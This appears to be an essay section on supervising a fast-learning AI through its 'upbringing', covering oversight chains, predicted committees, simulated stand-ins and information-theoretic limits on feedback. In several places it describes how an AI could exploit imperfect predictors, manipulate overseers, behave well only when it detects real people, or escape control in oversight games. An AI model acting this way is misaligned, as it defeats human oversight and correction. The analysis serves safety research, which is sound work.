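As the AI grows up, it may become more capable than its supervisor. Developers could use a series of AIs, each supervising one slightly more capable than itself. Byrnes considers a version in which each AI watches the thoughts of the one above and sends it rewards. He also considers a pyramid, in which several simpler AIs together guide a smarter one.

He sees no way to make this work at present. He doubts that an AI could follow the thoughts of an equally capable one, even with a thousandfold speed advantage, because each mind would have invented its own concepts. More importantly, the tower needs a safe AI at the bottom, and building one is the problem developers were trying to solve. If they had one, he would rather use it directly. His objection is strongest against a tower of brain-like AIs. A language model at the bottom would at least come from a different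 kind of training, but developers would still have to show it was trustworthy.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They then related each model's skill in both roles to its general ability, measured by Elo ratings from people's votes on chatbots. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*_G and the opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

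1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind in a game wins one time in eleven. A gap in general ability can lead to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. In a chain, the overseer must win at every step, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives Engels and colleagues' estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the number of steps that worked best.

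| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell as the gap grew. Shorter steps helped most in games where extra ability benefited the overseer more than its opponent. The models were also playing these roles on instruction. Their real attempts to escape or deceive might go better or worse, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for a brain-like AI.

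An upbringing has one advantage over these games: the AI starts out far less capable than its supervisor, and would remain so for the first subjective years. Developers could use that period to establish honesty, and expect less from AI supervisors later. But the games measure a single attempt, while supervision has to keep working. Engels and colleagues note that if a single failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control shrinks exponentially with time. With a 1% chance of failure each subjective month, a supervisor would have only a 9% chance of getting through a twenty-year childhood without a failure.

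### Would a predicted committee be enough?

For the hardest questions, developers might want a committee of people to deliberate, but weeks would pass for a fast AI during a single meeting. If a model could predict the committee's decision, the AI would have its answer at once, and some researchers doubt that the committee would then need to meet.

The argument began when a group of researchers who study human oversight claimed that people will always have to confirm that an AI is acting on human values. They reasoned that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, can't be in line with those values. They wanted people from varied backgrounds to deliberate carefully, with AI helping them notice their biases and see what their principles implied.

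A critic agreed that people are the source of information about human values but argued that an AI may not need to consult a committee of them. A committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good enough at predicting physical systems can predict what the committee would say about any proposal. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting adds nothing and may do harm, since an AI can manipulate real people. The critic also doubted that better deliberation would produce one correct answer, because people's conclusions depend on things like what they have recently read. The critic's alternative is for an AI to learn an account of human values that allows for people's inconsistency and disagreement.

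Developers could check the predictions by holding real committee meetings on a random sample of decisions. If the committee agreed with the prediction in all of 300 cases, the developers could be 95% confident that it would disagree in fewer than 1% of similar cases. At an hour each, the meetings would take 300 hours, which is feasible. But the result wouldn't cover proposals that the AI chose because the committee was predicted to approve them. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one that will pass can find the rare cases where the prediction is wrong, just as it can find the faults in a simulated friend.

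Predicting the committee's response protects against manipulation only if the AI can't address the predicted members either. If it can write the case for its own plan, it can privately test ten thousand versions on the predicted members, which it couldn't do to real people. Developers could have a separate program describe each plan in neutral terms and make the prediction.

The critic's argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but developers will have an imperfect one, and the current evidence on digital twins is poor. They could use a predicted committee for urgent everyday questions whose answers they can later reverse. For irreversible decisions, and for situations unlike any the real committee has discussed, they could pause the AI until the real committee meets.

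### Spending live contact on better stand-ins

When an agent has learned to exploit a partner model, Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording people interacting with the latest version of the agent and retraining the partner model on those recordings. In a childhood a thousand times faster than real time, developers might do this once per subjective year.

They would pause the AI for half an hour at a time while twenty copies of it each talked to a different person. Twenty pauses would use ten of the seventeen and a half hours of slowed contact and provide 200 hours of conversation. People would use the other seven and a half hours to talk to the original AI.

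Half of the meetings could start from situations chosen at random from the AI's past year. The rest could start from situations where several stand-ins disagree about what a person would do, or where the AI has been getting unusually good reactions. The people should include some who are impatient, unfair or determined to test the AI, since recordings of cooperative volunteers don't show such behaviour.

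Twenty more copies would meet stand-ins in the same situations, which would take about two seconds at full speed. Developers could then compare how often people and stand-ins felt that the AI had treated them fairly. Suppose the stand-ins say so 95% of the time. If people felt fairly treated at the same rate, there would be only a 1.6% chance that sixteen or fewer of the twenty people would say so. If people felt fairly treated only 70% of the time, that chance would be about 89%. If developers ran this test every year and counted sixteen or fewer as a failure, they would have about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty years, so they should repeat a failed test with new people before they discard any training.

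Developers should retrain the stand-ins only after the comparison, using both the new conversations and the old ones. They could set aside five conversations each year and never train on them, to check whether the stand-ins are getting better at predicting people. If they confirm a failure, they should return the AI to the last checkpoint that passed and improve the stand-ins before the AI lives through those years again. They could also recalibrate more often from then on.

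An AI might also learn to recognise stand-ins and behave well only with real people, who would then report no problem. To check for this, developers could remove the partners' side from the records of both sets of meetings and have another program guess which copies of the AI had met a person. If the program does much better than chance, the AI is treating people and stand-ins differently, and developers should find out how before leaving it with only stand-ins for another year.

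## How oversight bandwidth limits the values that can form

Reward models, simulated friends and AI supervisors can respond to a fast AI at any hour, but any information they have about what people want originally came from people. Oversight bandwidth is the amount of that information that reaches the AI per unit of time. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers ways to measure this bandwidth and to work out what goes wrong when it is too low.

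Information is measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so in Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

### Counting the bits

For example, if an AI is raised a thousand times faster than real time and developers lengthen the run by only 1% for slowed contact, a childhood of twenty subjective years includes 1.75 hours, or about 6,300 seconds, of that contact. Someone who spends all of it comparing pairs of acts, at five seconds per pair, makes about 1,260 comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, so together they provide at most about 1,260 bits.

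Real comparisons provide less than one bit each, because the AI gains a full bit only if it had no idea which act the person would prefer and the person never chooses by mistake. If the AI could already predict her choices with 90% accuracy, each answer provides 0.47 bits on average. If hurried reviewers pick the better act only 52.5% of the time, as in Xing's model of limited attention, each answer provides less than 0.002 bits, and all 1,260 answers provide about two bits in total.

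Speech carries much more information. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, from the French research organisation CNRS, describes a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. Speakers of some languages, such as Spanish, produce more syllables per second, but each syllable is easier to predict and so carries less information. Every language studied conveyed roughly 39 bits per second. At that rate, 1.75 hours of speech would carry about 250,000 bits.

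That figure reflects how hard it is to guess each syllable from the one before, but listeners who follow the whole sentence can guess much better. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts English text at about one bit per letter, so a lecture at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second. At that rate, 1.75 hours of speech contains about 80,000 bits.

Zheng and Meister also surveyed information rates in other tasks. An expert typist manages about 10 bits per second, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes in about 12 while memorising the cube, and a champion at memorising binary digits takes in about 5. Most of the rates were no more than a few times higher or lower than 10. Another neuroscientist objected in The New York Times (2024) that counting unconscious signals would make the figure far higher, but found the case convincing for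 conscious tasks. A brain implant therefore probably won't solve developers' bandwidth problem. Elon Musk has described his company Neuralink as a way to communicate with AI faster than fingers allow, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still manage only about 10 bits per second.

These rates all depend on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. When a typist presses a key harder, the text doesn't change, so the extra force doesn't count. For an upbringing, the relevant outcome is what the AI comes to want. When the observer says, "That wasn't fair, and I think you know why," her four-second sentence contains about 50 bits of English. But if the AI was already 90% sure she would disapprove, learning that she does provides only 0.15 bits. Her tone and choice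 of words may add something. The 250,000 bits are a ceiling, and the useful amount is probably far smaller.

Reviewers can also provide information without live contact. If they spend 5,000 hours on comparisons during the run, at two minutes each, they could provide up to 150,000 bits without slowing the AI. Developers who raise twenty AIs and keep the best one add at most another 4.3 bits, the amount needed to pick one from twenty.

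Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe what a decent person wants. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at a champion's pace for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 30 billion bits, and that the genome could contribute at most 6 billion more. A person's values have to fit within that total along with everything else the person knows, so the total is much too high to be a useful estimate of the values alone.

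The number of bits is also a poor guide to their importance. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes reorganised part of their visual cortex. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and adapting perfectly to that change would take only about two bits. Similarly, a single bit could determine whether a programmer's reward function makes a friend's suffering unpleasant or pleasant to the AI.

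### What amplification can't add

The mutual information between two things, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the average amount by which learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other. Suppose *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

If a detective writes a report using only a witness's statement, the report can't contain more evidence about the crime than the statement does, however clever the detective is. Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality.

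Here *X* is what people want, *Y* is the record of their verdicts, and *Z* is a reward model trained on that record. If developers train the reward model from scratch on 1,260 comparisons, it can score all 4 billion of the AI's thoughts, but those scores together contain at most 1,260 bits about what people want. The same kind of limit applies to a simulated friend fitted to twenty hours of recordings, and to a hierarchy of AI supervisors with any number of levels.

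Few developers would start from scratch, though. A reward model built on a language model also draws on the human-written text it was trained on, so that text belongs in *Y* too. The inequality limits amplification to the total information in its inputs, which may be enormous.

It also takes no account of computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, yet finding those moves can take vast calculation. A dozen principles might likewise settle thousands of cases their authors never considered. An AI supervisor that works out the answers adds no information about what people want, but the young AI may need those answers to behave well.

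Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about how far machine-made material can replace human material. It notes that language models trained purely on synthetic text often do worse than those trained on a mixture that includes some human writing. The essay still predicts that AIs will produce better training data than any human expert could, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This reasoning works for mathematics and programming, but checking an answer about what people want requires asking them or using information that already came from them.

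### Does isolation make values decay?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the data-processing inequality to argue that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, an AI that spends years with only other AIs between human check-ins will inevitably get worse.

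The proof represents perfectly safe behaviour as a probability distribution, π*, over everything an agent might write, and measures danger by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and what the agents actually write. In each round, the agents generate *N* samples and are then trained only on those samples. No new information about π* comes from outside, so the agents' information about it can't increase.

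A random sample can miss a rare kind of safe response, just as a random sample of recordings can miss a rare fault. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a response nor anything similar appears, training makes that response rarer on average, and so more likely to be missing from the next round. Eventually the agents either behave unsafely or narrow down to a few safe responses, and either change takes them further from π*.

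The inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss. The decay comes from the assumption about missing samples. Even with that assumption, the proof shows only that isolated systems typically degrade once some safe behaviour has become very rare, which is weaker than the claim that decay is inevitable.

A simple counterexample is an AI with a fixed reward function and a network that keeps learning. As the network changes, the reward function still contains as much information about people's wishes in year twenty as in year one. A brain-like AI would have a fixed part like this in its Steering Subsystem. The agents in the proof have no fixed part, because training refits each whole agent to whatever the group last wrote. They can filter the samples first, but the filter depends on their current state and may drift with them.

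Behaviour could even improve in isolation. An AI that has learned that cheating is wrong may take years to realise that exaggerating its part in a team's victory is a kind of cheating. It then behaves better without any new information.

A fixed reward function wouldn't be enough to keep the AI's values fixed. Approval Reward could work the same way for twenty years while the AI's friends changed what it had to do to win their approval, and the desires the AI learned from it could change for the worse.

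Wang and colleagues also ran experiments on two systems of agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner agent set problems and a solver agent learned from them by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Over 20 rounds, the researchers measured how easily an automated attack could get the agents to comply with 50 harmful requests. They also gave the agents TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about subjects such as health and law.

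The harmfulness of the reinforcement-learning system's answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and its TruthfulQA score fell. The system with memory lost resistance to the attack more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The agents were already giving quite harmful answers under attack when the experiment began. More importantly, no comparison group went through the same training with some human correction, so the decline may have come from the extra training rather than the isolation. Twenty rounds also can't show that a decline would continue indefinitely.

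The paper's other evidence is a selection of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one case, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents said they had joined and began writing its doctrines. The posts show that agents can reinforce one another's odd ideas, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

Still, an AI raised in simulation may lose behaviours it rarely uses. If nobody in its village is bereaved for ten subjective years, it may forget how to comfort someone who is grieving. Developers could keep such situations coming up without any live contact. They could also use the remedies Wang and colleagues suggest, which include an outside verifier, regular comparison with an earlier checkpoint and fresh data from the real world.

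### A minimum error when feedback is scarce

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, calculates how badly an AI must do if people can tell it only a limited amount. If there are *M* equally likely value profiles, each a complete description of what people might want, identifying the right one takes log₂ *M* bits. If the feedback provides *I* bits, the AI must guess with log₂ *M* − *I* bits of uncertainty left.

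That uncertainty can't be larger than the sum of two amounts. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability *P*, finding the right profile among the others takes at most log₂ *M* bits more. So

log₂ *M* − *I* ≤ 1 + *P* log₂ *M*

and therefore

*P* ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *M*

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Cao treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. People turn what they want into a judgement, then turn the judgement into something the AI can observe, such as a click. The capacity of the whole channel, *C*, can't exceed that of the narrower stage. If acting on the wrong profile causes a loss of at least *L*,

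expected loss ≥ *L* × (1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*)

A hundred independent yes-or-no questions, for example, would produce 2^100 possible profiles. With 40 bits of capacity and a loss of 1 for any wrong profile, the expected loss is at least 1 − 41/100 = 0.59.

Forty ordinary yes-or-no answers would do much worse, because they would leave 2^60 possible profiles and the AI would almost certainly pick a wrong one. To get close to 0.59, the feedback would have to reveal the entire profile about 40% of the time and nothing the rest, which also averages 40 bits.

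The calculation also treats an AI that gets one question wrong as no better than one that gets fifty wrong. If the loss were instead the share of questions it gets wrong, forty answers would let the AI get forty questions right, and it would guess about half of the other sixty correctly, for an expected loss of 0.3. This measure is often more realistic for an upbringing, though some single mistakes about values could be disastrous.

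### Many labels about the same people

Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't reduce the minimum loss, because the number of labels doesn't appear in its formula. This would be discouraging for developers who plan to use thousands of verdicts.

But the conclusion depends on how the labels relate to one another. In the analysis of many labels, Cao assumes that each one concerns a new target drawn independently of the rest, as if the AI met a different stranger every time and one stranger's answers revealed nothing about what the next would want. Earlier labels are then useless for the current decision, so the minimum loss doesn't depend on how many there are.

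In an upbringing, most labels would concern the same people, whose basic wishes stay much the same. With *m* labels about one fixed profile, the feedback can provide up to *mC* bits, and the formula becomes

expected loss ≥ *L* × (1 − (*mC* + 1) / log₂ *M*)

The number of labels matters when they describe a fixed target. In the example above, a second 40-bit label lowers the minimum from 0.59 to 0.19, and a third removes it.

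A version of Cao's limit still applies when all the labels miss the same information, as in the comparisons that Xing describes as hard because hidden. If reviewers never see the AI's motives, even ten thousand verdicts may provide no evidence of whether they would approve of those motives.

The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of what 1,260 perfect comparisons could achieve. If people's wishes could be described by the answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, the comparisons would provide enough information to settle them all. With 10,000 questions and no advance knowledge of the answers, the AI would have at least an 87% chance of getting one or more answers wrong.

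### Keeping up with growing errors

These counts assume that a corrected error stays corrected. In a mind that keeps learning, small errors may grow back, so people have to keep supplying information.

Suppose an error doubles every year, and we know only that it starts between −1 and 1. After a year, it lies between −2 and 2. One bit can tell us whether it is positive or negative, which halves the range. A correction can then shift the range back to −1 to 1. With less than one bit a year on average, the range would keep growing.

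The data-rate theorem in control theory generalises this. If an error grows by a factor *a* at each step, keeping it within bounds takes at least log₂ *a* bits per step. When many errors affect one another, engineers first find the independent directions in which the system changes, along with the growth factor λ for each (its eigenvalue). The minimum rate is then

*R* = sum of log₂ |λ| over every direction in which |λ| is greater than 1

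Errors that shrink on their own add nothing to the sum. In *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, Kawan and Yüksel (2019) credit general versions of the theorem to several groups, including Tatikonda and Mitter. They credit Nair and Evans, among others, with extending it to systems with ongoing random disturbances.

New random errors each year raise the minimum slightly. One bit a year is then not quite enough to control an error that doubles annually, because the range still widens a little each time. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that if the controller receives one of a fixed set of messages at each step, the number of possible messages must be at least one more than the whole-number part of the error's growth factor, *a*. An error that doubles therefore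 needs three possible messages instead of two. If it grows more slowly, one yes-or-no answer per step is enough.

The method suggests a way to run check-ins. Most messages report only which side of the target the system is on, but an occasional message reports whether the error is still within the assumed range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error. Similarly, a visitor might usually ask whether the AI has become a little too selfish or too self-sacrificing, but occasionally check whether something has gone much further wrong than expected.

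Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI has 1,000 independent errors that each double every subjective year. Controlling them takes at least 1,000 bits per subjective year. The table shows how many useful bits each second of slowed contact would have to provide.

| Speed-up (*S*) | Bits per second if the run grows by 1% | If it grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
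| 10,000 | 32 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 317 | 32 |

Comparisons that take five seconds each provide at most 0.2 bits per second. At a speed-up of 1,000 and with a 1% longer run, that is enough to control only about 63 of the 1,000 errors. Conversation at 13 bits per second could control them all if about a quarter of its information was new to the AI and concerned its errors, which seems optimistic. At a speed-up of 10,000, the AI would need 32 bits of such information per second, more than twice the total information rate of English speech by the same measure.

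Batched review could make up much of the shortfall. The 5,000 hours of comparisons would provide up to 7,500 bits per subjective year at a speed-up of 1,000. These verdicts would arrive late, but Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay doesn't raise the minimum rate. The errors would still be larger by the time anyone corrected them.

### Where values may not fit the theorem

The figure of 1,000 errors is arbitrary, and the amount of information the AI needs depends heavily on it. If all 1,000 came from ten underlying motives, such as a growing wish to win at any cost, ten bits a year might be enough. If the errors doubled every ten years instead of every year, the AI would need a tenth as much information.

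The simple formula also applies only to linear systems, in which an error twice as large grows twice as much. A mind is unlikely to be linear. An AI that tells small lies may stay at that level for years, then change quickly after it joins a group of friends who admire lying. Bad habits may also level off. Kawan and Yüksel explain that staying near one point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems, while similar methods solve all three for linear ones. Developers might therefore be able to keep an AI behaving well with little information, but be unable to correct one whose behavior had become much worse.

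The basic theorem assumes that the controller knows how the system responds to each correction. Parents often don't know this about their children. A scolding might make a child more honest or more secretive, and part of every conversation would be needed to find out which. The theorem also assumes that somebody can observe the errors, but an AI may have faults that neither it nor its reviewers have noticed.

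The AI may also misunderstand what it is told. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, messages normally arrive intact. Over a noisy channel, a high average rate isn't enough, because an early mistake keeps growing until later messages reveal it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure called anytime capacity, which is roughly the highest rate at which messages can get through if the chance of still misreading an old one has to fall fast enough as more arrive. Someone raising an AI would likewise have to use some of their contact time to check what the AI had made of earlier lessons.

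Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed target and a fixed list of things that can go wrong. As an AI grows up, it forms new concepts, which give it new ways to be unkind. People may also decide that the AI was right and they were wrong, in which case information that pulled it back towards their old opinion would do harm. The theorem is best seen as a reason to worry about fast-growing errors, not as a way to calculate how many minutes of conversation an AI needs.

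### What the AI already has before anyone speaks to it

All these limits look much less severe if the AI already has other information about what people want. Innate drives, recordings and text can supply much of this without slowing the AI, so live contact is needed only to settle what remains uncertain.

At 160 words a minute, a person could say about 17,000 words in 1.75 hours. A 100,000-word novel contains about six times as many, and the AI could read thousands of novels. The AI's social drives could also provide information. One megabyte of code for these drives could contain up to 8 million bits, over thirty times as many as 1.75 hours of speech at 39 bits per second.

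Suppose the AI can use what it has read to predict the answer to each of the hundred yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy. Its uncertainty about each answer then falls from one bit to 0.29 bits, and its total uncertainty from 100 bits to about 29. In principle, the 40 bits of feedback that previously left it with at least a 59% chance of failure are now more than enough.

In practice, people would have to find the mistakes. If the AI is wrong about exactly five of the hundred questions, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, and someone who already knew all five mistakes could pick out the right set with 27 yes-or-no answers. A visitor who doesn't know them may have to go through most of the questions to find them, and a count of bits doesn't include that work.

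Prior information is also scarcest where live contact is likely to matter most. Forethought describes a related problem in AI research. Today's models understand current techniques largely because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but no such record will exist for new techniques that AIs invent. An AI that grows up to face questions about copying minds or creating new ones would likewise have little human experience to draw on. Forethought expects future learning algorithms to need as few examples as people do, or fewer. This would help an AI learn more from each conversation, but it still couldn't learn what nobody had expressed there.

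An agent can also have information about human values without acting on it, like the sociopaths Byrnes mentions. An AI that had read every novel ever written could hold millions of bits of information about human values while almost none of it shaped its motives. If innate drives turn that knowledge into motives, live contact could have little left to do. If they don't, more hours of conversation may only make the AI better at predicting what people want to hear.

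### Measuring how much contact matters

Developers could test these ideas by giving matched learners different amounts of live human contact. Since no brain-like AI exists, they would have to begin with simpler agents that keep learning in a small simulated village. The results would be only indirect evidence about a more humanlike mind.

The village might have a hundred customs, each with two equally likely versions. For example, someone who finds food may be allowed to eat first or be required to share it. The experimenters choose the versions at random, so they know exactly how many bits a learner needs. They prepare two sets of recordings of village life, one revealing 90 of the customs and the other only 10.

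All learners start from the same saved state, with the same drives, and live for the same number of subjective years. For each set of recordings, one group gets no live contact, and the others get half an hour, 2 hours, 8 hours or 32 hours with people who know all the customs. Recordings of unrelated conversations fill the rest of the 32 hours, so every learner hears the same amount of speech. With ten learners in each of the ten groups, people would have to talk for 850 hours in total.

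The results would help show why contact matters. If learning depends mostly on prior information, learners with the fuller recordings should do almost as well after half an hour as after 32 hours, while the others keep improving with more contact. If a real person mainly serves to trigger a social drive, the first half hour should help both groups a great deal, and further hours should add little.

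Two more groups for each set of recordings would test the effects of live exchange and rate of contact. Learners in the first group would hear the full 32 hours of another learner's conversations without being able to reply. If they did as well as the learner who took part, the information would matter more than the live exchange. Learners in the second group would get 8 hours of contact spread over a life four times as long. If errors grow between conversations, they should do worse than learners who got the same 8 hours in a shorter life. The data-rate theorem predicts a sharp drop below some rate of contact.

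With ten learners per group, the experiment would reliably detect only large differences between two groups, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The experimenters could add fifty learners to the low-contact groups with only 25 more hours of conversation, half an hour for each learner.

The experimenters should test each learner twice, right after its last conversation and again after five more subjective years without one. Each time, they would ask it what the customs are, then watch what it does when following a custom puts it at a disadvantage and nobody seems to be looking. Some learners might describe a custom correctly but break it in private. These learners would know the custom but not care about it, so the experimenters would need to change the learners' drives instead of giving them more contact.
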